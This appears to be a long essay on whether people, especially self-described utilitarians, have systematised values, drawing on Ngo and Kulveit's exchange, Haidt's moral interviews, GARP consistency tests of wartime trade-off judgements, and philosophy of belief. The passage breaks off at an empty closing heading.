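# Do people have systematised values? Inner conflict, self-described utilitarians and how far values should be unified

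## What value systematisation is and why its presence in people is disputed

Value systematisation is the process by which an agent comes to treat the things it used to care about as instances of something simpler and broader. For example, someone who has always hated lying and cruelty may come to think that both are bad because they make people's lives worse, and may from then on care about how well people's lives go. The term comes from *Value systematization* by the researcher Richard Ngo (2023). The clearest human example he could offer was utilitarianism, the moral view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. In his account, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

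Jan Kulveit, another researcher, doubted the example in a comment on the post. Many people who describe themselves as "hardcore utilitarians" did not seem to him to be so, and looked more like a system in which a "somewhat confused verbal part fights with other parts" and sometimes suppresses them.

If Ngo is right, a utilitarian who states her principle is telling us what she values, whereas Kulveit's view implies that she is telling us what one side of an internal conflict wants her to value, and that her words may not predict her behaviour well. Neither offered data on utilitarians. They also used "coherent" and "systematised" for things that may not go together, so it is worth defining both terms before looking at the evidence.

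### Ngo's account of values and how they change

Ngo wrote his post to explain how AI systems might come to have coherent and possibly dangerous aims, and he discussed people mainly to provide intuitions. He defines values as concepts that an agent considers desirable in themselves, such as happiness, freedom, respect and love. Goals are outcomes that instantiate values, such as a successful career, a good partner or a place in a close community. Strategies are ways of reaching goals, and an agent typically discards a strategy that stops working. Ngo admits that nobody can cleanly divide motives into intrinsic and instrumental ones, and he uses "goals" for the unclear cases in between.

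Ngo defines value systematisation as an agent's "learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases" of simpler and more broadly scoped values. The model is the history of science, in which physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as the product of traits that raised genetic fitness. A scientist who unifies beliefs in this way has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. A person who unifies values has no such data, so Ngo instead weighs simplicity against the wish to preserve existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism. A perfectly conservative person would keep every value she has, including those that clash, while someone who cared only about simplicity might give up nearly all of them for one simple value. Ngo regards neither extreme as desirable. He thinks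 utilitarianism attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, because it requires them to accept many conclusions that others find repugnant. He also gives milder cases, such as a person who extends a concern for family and friends to a much larger circle, or who combines several separate worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist.

Systematisation can demote the values it starts from. In one of Ngo's examples, a person values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever a lie is useful. One commenter on the post asked why anybody would make such a change. If you care about X, Y and Z and notice a simple principle W that would generate all three, you still care about X, Y and Z. You might use W as a shorthand for quick decisions, but you would keep checking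 it against the things you really want. Ngo replied that X, Y and Z are usually less definite than this supposes. A person with two moral rules has no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and may have no answer to a question like "what counts as lying?". Unifying the rules supplies the answers but also changes the rules. This is a good explanation of why someone might want a system, but it doesn't establish that a person who adopts one has stopped caring about X, Y and Z in the old way, which Kulveit doubts.

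Kulveit also objected more generally that people have no special process of systematisation. He argued that the brain constantly runs models at many levels of abstraction, and that each level adjusts to reduce its prediction errors relative to the more concrete levels below and the more abstract ones above. For example, a person learns from the sensation of cold a general aim of staying warm, and under that a set of aims about clothing. Ngo answered that this is what he calls low-level systematisation, the ordinary formation of general concepts, as when a child sees a dozen cats and arrives at the concept of a cat. He meant high-level systematisation, which people do explicitly, by abstract reasoning. He distinguished the two on the grounds that some people systematise far more than others of similar intelligence, so what they do more of cannot be something everyone does constantly.

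Kulveit was not fully persuaded. He suspected that a good deal of apparent high-level systematisation is the low-level process at work on language. His example was the American founders' list of rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, which he thought read more like the work of someone who found words that resonated than the result of abstract reasoning about values. That seems plausible for many moral slogans. "Maximise welfare" could resonate deeply with a person, and they could say so sincerely, without their having reorganised their other values very much.

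Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. People begin by wanting to do good in general and come to care mostly about a particular cause, or begin by valuing friendship and come to value a few particular friends. He sees this as complementary to systematisation. When an agent has unified all its values but one, the remaining value adds disproportionate complexity, and the agent can simplify a great deal by dropping it. If people work like this, a near-utilitarian with one extra attachment should tend to lose it over time. Ngo offers this mechanism as a possibility and has no evidence that it operates in people.

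The two men may disagree less than the exchange suggests. Ngo, writing later as ricraz in *ricraz's Shortform*, described how ordinary moral motives, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into "utilitarian subagents", meaning agent-like parts of a mind. A person with a utilitarian subagent can also have other parts with different goals.

### Utilitarianism, deontology and the appeal of a system

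The usual rival to utilitarianism is deontology, the view that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) quotes a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which the two views give different answers. A transplant surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. He could save all five by killing a healthy person with the right blood type and transplanting that person's organs. If the only consequences are one death in place of five, utilitarianism requires him to operate. (Utilitarians often reply that there would be other consequences, such as widespread fear of hospitals.) A deontologist can say that he must not kill an innocent person for their organs, and that the number of lives saved is irrelevant.

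Most people side with the deontologist here. But Thomson also describes the driver of a trolley with failed brakes, who can let it run into five people on the track or steer it onto a spur where it will kill one. Most people think he may steer, and some think he must. In both stories, acting kills one person and saves five, so anyone who gives opposite answers needs to explain why, and few people have an explanation ready. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement among ethicists that common-sense morality is "a bit of a mess", and it presents moral theory as an attempt to resolve such tensions in a principled way. A good theory must be simple, coherent and accurate, with accuracy judged against common-sense intuitions. This is close to Ngo's trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, except that a philosopher can finish her theory, and believe it, without coming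 to want what it recommends.

Deontologists can also be systematisers. Ngo tends to use them as his example of people whose values remain unsystematised, with no procedure for settling clashes. That description fits someone with a list of separate prohibitions, but it fits Kant badly, since he tried to derive all moral duties from a single principle, the categorical imperative. Utilitarianism is therefore one of several ways to unify a morality, so evidence that a person's morality is simple isn't yet evidence that it is utilitarian.

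### Haidt's interviews about harmless offences

Ngo thinks people feel a stronger urge to systematise in morality than in other areas. Hardly anyone, for example, tries to unify their tastes in food. He also thinks people differ in how much they systematise. He says many Westerners have organised their moral intuitions around avoiding harm, so they condemn harmless taboo violations much less often than other people do. He names no study, but the claim closely matches the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which another commenter raised.

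*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports interviews with 360 people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. Each city's sample had four groups of thirty: richer adults, poorer adults, richer children and poorer children. The adults heard five stories written to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks it and eats it. For comparison, the interviews also covered ordinary violations, including a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, and a boy who goes to school without the required uniform.

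After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly OK, and why. The interviewer then asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the respondent, and whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way". Finally, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one of them was bad. Haidt and his colleagues defined a moralising stance as wanting to interfere and holding the act wrong everywhere.

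In Philadelphia, they recruited richer adults on the main walkway of the University of Pennsylvania and poorer adults outside a McDonald's in a poor neighbourhood nearby. The percentages who said the person should be stopped or punished were as follows.

| Story | Penn students | Working-class Philadelphians |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a child off a swing | 100 | 100 |
| Breaking the school uniform rule | 62 | 83 |
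| Cleaning with the flag | 0 | 50 |
| Breaking the deathbed promise | 3 | 20 |
| Eating the dog | 10 | 80 |
| Siblings kissing | 57 | 87 |
| Sex with the chicken | 27 | 80 |

The 73 per cent that people quote from this research is the share of Penn students who would leave the man with the chicken alone. The other 27 per cent, about eight of the thirty students, wanted to interfere, compared with twenty-four of the thirty people at McDonald's. By coincidence, 73 per cent is also the share of the Penn group's responses, over all five stories, that were "fully permissive", meaning that the student neither wanted to interfere nor thought the act wrong everywhere.

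The students said they would be bothered in 65 per cent of the harmless cases, close to the 73 per cent for their working-class neighbours, but they called the act wrong to any degree in only 40 per cent of cases, against their neighbours' 85 per cent. Of the reasons the students gave, 59 per cent concerned harm, rights, justice or freedom of choice, compared with 16 per cent for the working-class group. So the students felt the disgust but did not let it decide their judgement. Ngo can fairly take this as a sign that they judge by fewer considerations than other people do. But it is also awkward for him, because it is a small example of what Kulveit describes, a stated principle overriding a reaction that is still there.

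One objection is that the working-class respondents may also have been applying a harm principle, and merely saw more harm. *Harm mediates the disgust-immorality link*, a paper from the psychologist Kurt Gray's laboratory, makes a similar argument, that perceptions of harm connect disgust with condemnation even when the act is supposedly harmless. Haidt and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by repeating the analysis with only the cases in which the respondent had said that nobody was hurt and that the act would be bothersome. The gap grew, with support for interference at 78 per cent among the working-class adults and 16 per cent among the students. Differences in stated beliefs about victims therefore can't explain the gap in these cases, though an unspoken sense of harm still could.

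In the permissive groups, answers about harm predicted moral verdicts better than answers about being bothered did, while in the moralising groups the reverse was true. Haidt and his colleagues could not tell whether the permissive respondents looked for harm to reach their verdicts or mentioned it afterwards to justify them. The same doubt applies to the kissing story, the only one of the five in which most of the adults interviewed found some potential harm and the only one in which a majority of Penn students wanted to interfere. Respondents may have noticed a real danger to the siblings, or they may have been revolted and then looked for a danger.

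Ngo's "many Westerners" is also too broad, since the people outside McDonald's were Westerners. Haidt says social class made much more difference than nationality, and Brazilian university students answered more like Penn students than like poorer Brazilians. It is unclear which aspect of class mattered. In Philadelphia, the students were all White and averaged nearly sixteen years of schooling, while the working-class adults were all Black and averaged eleven and a half.

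The answers don't make the students utilitarians either. In *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* (1992), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, Haidt looked at cases where the respondent called the act wrong, victimless and bothersome. The Penn students still opposed interference. Haidt took them to believe that people have a right to do such things, and a belief in rights fits deontology at least as well as utilitarianism. The interviewers also asked only for judgements about strangers in stories. They did not observe what any respondent did about a real neighbour, or whether the students lived by the standard they applied.

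### Four properties that people run together

Kulveit found it intuitively clear that some people have more inner conflict than others, and he thought that this conflict makes them act less coherently. His remark links two properties, freedom from inner conflict and consistency of choice. A person's choices are consistent if they could all come from one stable ranking of the options, whatever that ranking contains. The dispute about utilitarians involves two more properties. One is having values that rest on few principles, which is what Ngo's definition is about, and the other is acting as one's professed theory says one should. Perhaps the four tend to occur together, but a person can have any one of them without the others.

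Ines, an invented person, gives away three hundred euros every month. She has to choose between a brother who is often in debt, a hospice in her town, and a charity that buys mosquito nets for people she will never meet.

Suppose Ines calls herself a utilitarian and believes that the nets do the most good. She nevertheless gives to her brother whenever he is short of money, to the hospice when he isn't, and to the nets only when the hospice has enough. She always keeps to this order. When asked why, she mentions an old family debt, a nurse who was kind to her mother and a dislike of distant institutions, none of which reduces to another. She sleeps badly after every transfer. Her choices are consistent, but the ranking they follow has several sources, troubles her and contradicts the utilitarianism she professes.

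In another version of the case, Ines has thought the matter through and accepts a single principle, that she should do the most good, but her conduct is inconsistent. She picks the nets over the hospice, the hospice over her brother, and her brother over the nets, and each time she pays a small fee to redirect the money. No ranking could produce those three choices, because it would have to place the nets above themselves. She is torn throughout, and when she picks her brother over the nets she goes against her own theory. She closely resembles the utilitarian Kulveit has in mind. He and Ngo disagree about whether her one principle is what she values or only what she thinks about value.

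A person can have peace of mind without any of the rest. Ines could cheerfully make the same circular choices, justify each one with a different maxim ("charity has no borders", "look after your own town", "blood is thicker than water"), call herself a utilitarian when asked, and never notice a problem.

She could also be entirely faithful to her professed theory and have nothing else, if the theory were permissive enough. Suppose she professes many separate duties, to family, neighbours, strangers and people who have helped her, and holds that none outranks another and that she may follow whichever she likes when they clash. She can then go round the same circle every few months, agonising over each gift, without ever acting against her professed beliefs. Utilitarianism allows her much less room, since under it one of the three gifts will nearly always be the right one.

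## Consistent moral choice without a single overriding value

Ines can give to her brother, the hospice and the mosquito-net charity in a fixed order for three unrelated reasons and still choose consistently. But she is an invented example, and real people with several moral values might contradict themselves all the time. Economists can test whether they do without knowing anyone's motives.

### How choices can contradict each other

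Economists use a method called revealed preference to infer how a person ranks options from what she chooses. When she picks one option and could have had another, she reveals that she ranks it at least as high as the other. A single choice is weak evidence, but choices from several overlapping sets of options can together reveal a ranking or show that no ranking fits them.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests whether a person's choices are consistent. Suppose her choices reveal that she ranks x at least as high as y, either because she picked x when y was available or through a chain of such picks (x over w, then w over y). GARP requires that her choices never also reveal that she ranks y strictly above x. Because of the chains, two picks can conflict even if the options she picked never appeared on the same menu.

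The test needs an assumption about what people want. Without one, nobody could fail it, because any choices would be consistent for someone who was indifferent between all the options. The usual assumption is that people prefer more of a good thing to less.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied this test to moral judgement, with human lives as the good things. In their dilemma, country A is certain to win a long war against country B, whose rulers started it against their civilians' will. If A fights on with conventional weapons, a great many soldiers will die, about half from each side and nearly all of them drafted young men. If A bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. A can also combine the two strategies.

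In one scenario, seven million soldiers are at risk, and A would have to kill two million civilians to save them all. The respondent has three options, written as millions of surviving civilians and soldiers, in that order: (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 7). In another scenario, six million soldiers and three million civilians are at risk, and the options are (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6).

Suppose a person picks (1, 3) in the first scenario and (0, 6) in the second. Each answer looks reasonable, the first as a compromise and the second as the way to save the most lives. But no single ranking that prefers more lives to fewer allows both:

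1. She picked (1, 3) when (0, 7) was available, so she ranks (1, 3) at least as high as (0, 7).
2. She must rank (0, 7) above (0, 6), because it has a million more surviving soldiers and no fewer civilians.
3. She picked (0, 6) when (1, 4) was available, so she ranks (0, 6) at least as high as (1, 4).
4. She must rank (1, 4) above (1, 3), because it has a million more surviving soldiers and the same number of civilians.

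Together, the four steps rank (1, 3) above itself. Her trade-offs show the same contradiction. In the first scenario, she accepted four million extra deaths among soldiers to spare a million civilians, but in the second she refused to accept two million to spare the same number.

Under GARP, she can compromise in some scenarios and not in others. She could pick (0, 7) in the first scenario and (1, 4) in the second without contradiction, since she would be rejecting the high price and accepting the low one. Guzmán and colleagues also assume that a person will want at least as many soldiers in exchange for each additional civilian she sacrifices as she did for the one before, but the example doesn't depend on that assumption.

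### The war dilemma experiment

In 2016, Guzmán and colleagues recruited American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them a dollar each for about fifteen minutes' work. They analysed answers from the 1,745 who finished the survey and passed its attention and English comprehension checks. Each person saw 21 scenarios in random order. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from two to seven million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and seven soldiers. Killing all the civilians therefore always led to the fewest deaths. The researchers treat that as the utilitarian answer and sparing every civilian as the deontological one. Six scenarios offered only these two extremes, as ordinary trolley cases do, and the other fifteen offered at least one compromise.

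Every participant then answered the same 21 scenarios again with one fact changed. In the baseline framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other framing, the civilians had supported the war (for 845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (for the remaining 900). The researchers varied which framing came first. They asked participants to choose what they felt was morally right, and warned them that this might differ from what they thought was right.

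71 per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once across the two framings. The table gives the results for each framing, and its last rows give the two numbers that describe the average answer.

| | Both unwilling (baseline) | Civilians supported the war | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised at least once (%) | 64 | 57 | 47 |
| Saved the most lives all 21 times (%) | 17 | 29 | 10 |
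| Spared every civilian all 21 times (%) | 14 | 9 | 36 |
| No GARP violation, all participants (%) | 71 | 78 | 77 |
| No GARP violation, compromisers only (%) | 59 | 64 | 58 |
| Weight on civilians (α) | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity to the exchange rate (σ) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

Between 71 and 78 per cent of participants never violated GARP within a framing, so the median number of violations was zero. About 94 per cent made seven or fewer, out of a possible 152. To test how hard it was to be this consistent, the researchers simulated respondents who answered at random, and their median was 61 violations. A stricter test built each artificial respondent by drawing an answer to each scenario from the answers real people had given to it. Like real people, these respondents were on average more willing to bomb when bombing saved more soldiers, but their answers did not come from an individual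 ranking. Their median was 45 violations in the baseline framing, and 38 and 36 in the others.

The overall pass rate slightly overstates how consistent participants were, because someone who gives the same extreme answer 21 times can't contradict herself, and almost a third of participants did that in the baseline framing. The compromisers are a better test because they could easily have contradicted themselves, and most of them still had no violations. Guzmán and colleagues also compared them with simulated people who were consistent except for one random slip. In the baseline framing, 59 per cent of the real compromisers had no violations, compared with 39 per cent of the simulated people.

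Compromises were too common to be slips. Compromisers took an intermediate option 58 per cent of the time when one was available, and 85 per cent of them did so at least three times in a framing.

People who want to look consistent can easily do so by choosing the same extreme option every time. Guzmán and colleagues recount that Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, who ran GARP tests on children, could not use economists as a comparison group because many of them had done this, and confessed afterwards that they wanted to avoid embarrassing violations. Some people may adopt a single moral principle for a similar reason, as the safest way to avoid contradicting themselves, but the war dilemma does not test this.

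### A formula for the average answer

To estimate how much civilians and soldiers counted, the researchers took the average answer to each scenario and found a formula that would generate it. They call it a rightness function. It gives every combination of c surviving civilians and s surviving soldiers a score, and the best available option is the one that scores highest:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

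The first parameter, α, is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1. At 0.5, civilians and soldiers count equally. The estimate was 0.61 when neither group was willing, so civilians counted for more. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

The second parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the answers respond to the exchange rate between soldiers and civilians. If each civilian death saves one per cent more soldiers, the ratio of surviving soldiers to surviving civilians in the best option rises by about σ per cent. A person with σ near zero would keep that ratio fixed whatever the exchange rate, while one with a very high σ would nearly always go to one extreme or the other. The estimates were close to 2 in all three framings. At exactly 2 the formula becomes much simpler:

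v(c, s) = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

If each civilian death saves two soldiers and any mix of civilian and soldier deaths can be chosen, the best option under the estimated parameters saves about 56 per cent of the soldiers in the baseline framing, 67 per cent when the civilians had supported the war, and 32 per cent when the soldiers had volunteered. A utilitarian would save all the soldiers in all three framings, since that leaves the most people alive.

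Someone can therefore weight the two groups equally without being a utilitarian. The utilitarian function is c + s, in which every survivor adds the same amount. In the fitted function, each further survivor in a group adds less than the one before, so the best option always includes some survivors from each group.

The formula describes an average and may not describe many individuals. A group made up half of utilitarians and half of people who would never bomb a civilian would also have a middling average, even though nobody in it compromised. The evidence that individuals weigh the two values comes from the compromisers' own answers.

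### One ranking from two values

The compromisers' answers are evidence that people can make consistent moral judgements without a single overriding value. Most of them gave weight to both saving the most lives and sparing civilians, yet they answered as if from one ranking. Passing GARP is therefore no evidence that a self-described utilitarian has only one value, because the choices of someone who balances two values can also pass.

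The compromisers' choices maximise a single function, v, but this does not make them systematisers in Ngo's sense, because the fitted function still has a separate term for each of the original values. Any perfectly consistent set of choices of this kind maximises some function, even the choices of someone with a dozen unrelated concerns. If that were enough for systematisation, every consistent person would be a systematiser by definition. The word "utility" may add to the confusion, because economists use it for any function that ranks options. Guzmán and colleagues chose "rightness" partly so that readers would not mistake such a function for a utilitarian one.

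Only 367 of the 1,745 participants (21 per cent) answered as though one value overrode the other, giving the same extreme answer in every scenario of both framings, and that number includes those who always spared the civilians. The shares for each framing also suggest that some people only looked like utilitarians. Seventeen per cent always saved the most lives in the baseline framing, compared with 29 per cent when the civilians had supported the war and 10 per cent when the soldiers had volunteered, although the number of deaths was the same in each case. So at least some of the people who always chose the fewest deaths must also have cared about who had consented to the war, but faced a framing in which both concerns led to the same choice.

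The researchers did not ask participants about their moral theories, so we don't know how many of the 17 per cent would call themselves utilitarians. Because the researchers asked about feelings, a participant could also believe that saving the most lives is right but say that a compromise feels better. Kulveit would expect some self-described utilitarians to be like this.

### A new ranking for each situation

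Guzmán and colleagues explain their results with what they call a moral trade-off system, which they think evolved because our ancestors had many conflicting obligations. Their example is a forager with a poor catch and a sick brother, whose neighbour has ten fish left and won't share enough of them. The forager feels he must help his brother and must not steal. According to the theory, different mental systems deal with kinship and with the exchange of favours, and each produces its own assessment of the situation. When the assessments conflict, one process weighs them and constructs a rightness function to score the options, another works out which options are available, and a third finds the available option with the highest score. The forager may feel that it would be right to take three fish, without being aware of the calculation that produced the feeling.

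The theory also holds that the mind builds the rightness function for the situation at hand, and that the function then fades from memory. If so, people who pass GARP in 21 questions about one war have shown only that they kept to one ranking for several minutes. They may not have a lasting system of values, and they may not trade lives at a similar rate in an earthquake.

Guzmán and colleagues found that 78 per cent of participants answered differently in the two framings, and that most of these people had no violations within either framing. They infer that the participants built one ranking, used it consistently, and then replaced it with another. But a permanent ranking would produce the same answers if it covered who had agreed to the war as well as how many people died. Someone who has always believed that volunteers should bear more of the risk would move towards sparing civilians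 when she learned that the soldiers had volunteered, without needing a new ranking.

The way the answers changed fits this alternative at least as well. It would be odd to spare more civilians when they had supported the war than when they had opposed it, or to save more soldiers when they were volunteers than when they were conscripts. Among participants, 69 per cent never did either in any scenario, compared with fewer than one per cent of simulated respondents. The figure is still 62 per cent without the 367 people whose answers never changed. So most people seem to have brought some stable view about consent to both framings, whether or not they also constructed a fresh ranking each time. A more direct test of the temporary ranking would be to give the same people the same scenarios months later, or to keep the exchange rates and change the story.

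### The dispute with Joshua Greene

The psychologist Joshua Greene's well-known dual-process model makes compromises of this kind surprising. He started from the trolley cases, in which many people who accept steering the trolley towards one person to save five object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. In Greene's model, the thought of pushing the man triggers an automatic emotional response against harming him, which produces a deontological judgement, while slower, more deliberate reasoning about the number of lives produces a utilitarian one. The model holds that people switch between the two judgements as features of the case make the emotion stronger or weaker.

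Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, points out that these are two separate empirical claims. Deontological judgements could come from automatic processes even if utilitarian ones did too, so evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other. The war dilemma mainly concerns the emotional side of the model. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested in a 2012 paper that the emotional response to harming an innocent person works like an alarm bell, whose demands are non-negotiable. On this view, a person cannot weigh a prohibition on killing against the number of lives she would save in the way she can weigh a wish for cake against a wish to lose weight. They acknowledged that this was speculative and called for a test.

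Guzmán and colleagues argue that if moral judgements came from two competing processes, one prohibiting killing and the other maximising lives saved, nobody would choose an intermediate option in the war dilemma except by accident. Killing one million civilians instead of two million still violates the prohibition and does not save the most lives, so neither process would favour it. Yet most participants repeatedly chose such options.

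Greene replied in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), that the model allows for compromises and for responses to changing numbers. He cited earlier work on "integrative moral judgment", in which he and Amitai Shenhav proposed that people combine emotional aversion with an assessment of consequences.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had missed their main point. They had found compromises that respect GARP, which are much harder to explain than compromises alone, and simulated respondents who only reacted to the numbers had violated GARP dozens of times. They added that the work on integrative judgement only tested whether people found extreme options acceptable, and did not specify how many civilians a person would think it right to kill when her aversion and her assessment conflicted. They concluded that no version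 of the dual-process model can explain their results.

I think they are right about the alarm bell but go too far about the rest. Suppose a person's aversion to killing civilians and her count of lives each contribute to a total score, and she chooses the option with the highest score. She has two processes, but her choices will be consistent. Greene and Shenhav may not have spelled out such a model, but having two processes doesn't rule it out. The trade-off system itself begins with several mental systems that disagree. The two theories differ over whether, and how, the mind combines the outputs of its systems.

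Guzmán and colleagues also argue that deliberate reasoning can't explain consistent compromises, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between options and check every new answer against them. But a simple conscious rule would also work. Suppose someone always picks the middle option on the list and, when two options share the middle, takes the one with more survivors. She will make fifteen compromises in the 21 scenarios and never contradict herself in the way the worked example shows, without having to remember any earlier answer. Her picks happen to be the ones that maximise civilians spared multiplied by soldiers saved, with ties going to the option that leaves more people alive. Most compromisers can't have followed this particular rule, since they took extreme options too often, but because such a rule is possible, consistent compromises are not proof of an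 unconscious optimiser.

Many cognitive scientists have also rejected Greene's theory on empirical grounds, according to Dale and Gawronski's *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. Greene gave up part of it in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), where he accepted the psychologist Wim De Neys's argument that dilemmas like the footbridge do not set a fast process against a slow one. He writes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision", and he still sees strong evidence, chiefly from people with brain lesions, that distinct processes produce conflicting emotional and rational responses.

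Both theories describe a mind with conflicting sources of moral judgement, which matters more to the disagreement between Ngo and Kulveit than which theory is right. The war dilemma also gives some reason to doubt Kulveit's link between inner conflict and incoherent action, because people with conflicting concerns can still give consistent answers. However, the researchers did not measure how torn anyone felt, so they can't say whether the people with the strongest conflicts were also the least consistent.

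### Consistency in giving money

The war dilemma is unusually clear-cut. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* objects that real situations have no explicit exchange rate like the one between soldiers and civilians, and that people who recognise a decision as a moral one generally avoid active trade-offs. The participants also had nothing to lose by their answers.

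Economists had earlier applied GARP to choices that cost people money, including James Andreoni and John Miller in *Giving according to GARP* (2002) and Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits in *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007). In these experiments, a participant divides a sum between herself and someone else several times, and the experimenter varies how much the other person receives for each unit she gives up. Both teams found that most people's giving was consistent or close to it, and that people differed widely in generosity.

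In an invented example of inconsistent giving, Ines has ten euros, and a stranger will receive three euros for each one she gives up. She keeps all ten. Later she has twelve euros, and the stranger will receive only fifty cents for each one she gives. She gives four, leaving herself eight euros and the stranger two. In the first round she could have had eight euros while the stranger received six, which is no worse for her and better for the stranger than the outcome she later chose, so she seems to rank keeping ten above that later outcome. In the second round she could have kept twelve euros, which is better for her than keeping ten and no worse for the stranger, so she also seems to rank the outcome she chose above keeping ten. No stable way of weighing her own money against the stranger's could lead her to make both choices.

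As in the war dilemma, this reasoning assumes that more is always better. A person who dislikes inequality might sometimes want a stranger to have less. Her choices could then fail the test even though they follow a definite ranking.

People who never give anything away pass the test easily, as do people who always split the final amounts equally and utilitarians who value a euro equally whoever receives it. A utilitarian of this kind would give everything when the stranger receives three euros for each euro given, and nothing when the stranger receives fifty cents.

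## What it takes to be a utilitarian and not only to call oneself one

People can give money away as a utilitarian would for reasons unrelated to utilitarianism, so we can't tell from consistent choices whether people who call themselves utilitarians are right. We need to know what would make someone a utilitarian before we look at how these people behave.

Pavel, another invented person, says he is a utilitarian and that only welfare ultimately matters to him, no matter whose it is. His father has Parkinson's disease. Pavel spends 1,500 euros a month on a private nurse so that his father can stay in his own flat, although he would be safe, but less happy, in a decent public care home nearby. Pavel also gives 150 euros a month to a charity that buys mosquito nets. By his own estimate, the money for the nurse would save three or four children's lives a year if he gave it to the charity instead,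 and he doesn't claim that his father's extra happiness outweighs that.

Pavel might mean only that he believes the theory, which he could do while caring very little about strangers. Or he might mean that he values everyone's welfare, though he could value other things too. Ngo's claim that utilitarians end up caring mainly about welfare is stronger than either.

### Sincere statements

Pavel means what he says, and some philosophers think that such sincerity is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2017) calls their view intellectualism and cites Saul Kripke's principle that a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes it. On that view, Pavel believes utilitarianism. But "only welfare matters to me" is also a report about his motives, and people make sincere mistakes about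 their motives, so Kulveit's doubts about utilitarians don't depend on their lying.

J. J. C. Smart's version of utilitarianism links believing the theory to having a motive. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), where Smart defends the theory and Bernard Williams attacks it, Smart holds that ultimate moral principles express attitudes or feelings, so anyone who sincerely accepts utilitarianism expresses a feeling. He calls this feeling generalised benevolence, a disposition to seek happiness, or at least good consequences, for all mankind or all sentient beings. But he thinks it is present in any group with whom it is worth discussing ethics, so it can't distinguish utilitarians from other people. He also allows that perhaps no ethical system appeals to the same person in every mood. Pavel, for example, could sincerely express generalised benevolence over dinner with friends and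 feel something else at his father's bedside an hour later.

Greenberg (2018) gives an example of a doubtful self-description. In a talk to effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, Spencer Greenberg said that deciding there is one true value doesn't immediately make a person's brain treat it as the only valuable thing. After reading some philosophy, he had come to think that all his values for the world at large concerned the happiness and suffering of conscious beings. He later decided that he also cared about people believing true things, and about not doing a great deal of harm on the way to helping. He thinks he was mistaken about his own values at first, but they might have changed instead, since he also thinks that values shift under reflection. If they didn't change, one of his two sincere descriptions was false.

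### Judgements on reflection

Perhaps we should give more weight to what Pavel concludes when he thinks carefully. The philosophers Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold a similar view about belief. They think a person's beliefs are what govern her thoughtful responses, and that habits and automatic reactions belong to something else, which Gendler calls alief. A man on a glass floor high above the ground may tremble and still believe it will hold him. On this approach, Pavel would be a utilitarian with a strong reflex about his father.

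Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that Gendler draws the line between belief and alief in the wrong place. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term her black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment than when other students do, and the bias affects her grading and her view of job applicants. Gendler would say that Juliet has egalitarian beliefs, which respond to evidence, and racist aliefs, which respond only to habit. Schwitzgebel replies that automatic reactions often do respond to evidence. For example, someone who starts parking in a new place soon walks towards it without thinking. Explicit judgements, meanwhile, can strongly resist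 evidence, and he suspects that Juliet's egalitarianism owes so much to her politics that contrary evidence would be slow to change it.

He accepts that the man on the glass floor believes the floor is safe, because the trembling is a narrow exception to how the man otherwise thinks and acts. Juliet's bias also affects her explicit judgements about particular people, so it is much harder to dismiss as a reflex.

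The same is true of Pavel. He compared four nursing agencies, made a spreadsheet of their fees, and arranged to work from home on Thursdays so that the nurse could have a day off. He has thought harder about this than about anything he has done for the net charity. His considered judgements include one general judgement that money should go where it does the most good, and many particular ones that this month's money should go to the nurse.

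### The whole pattern of dispositions

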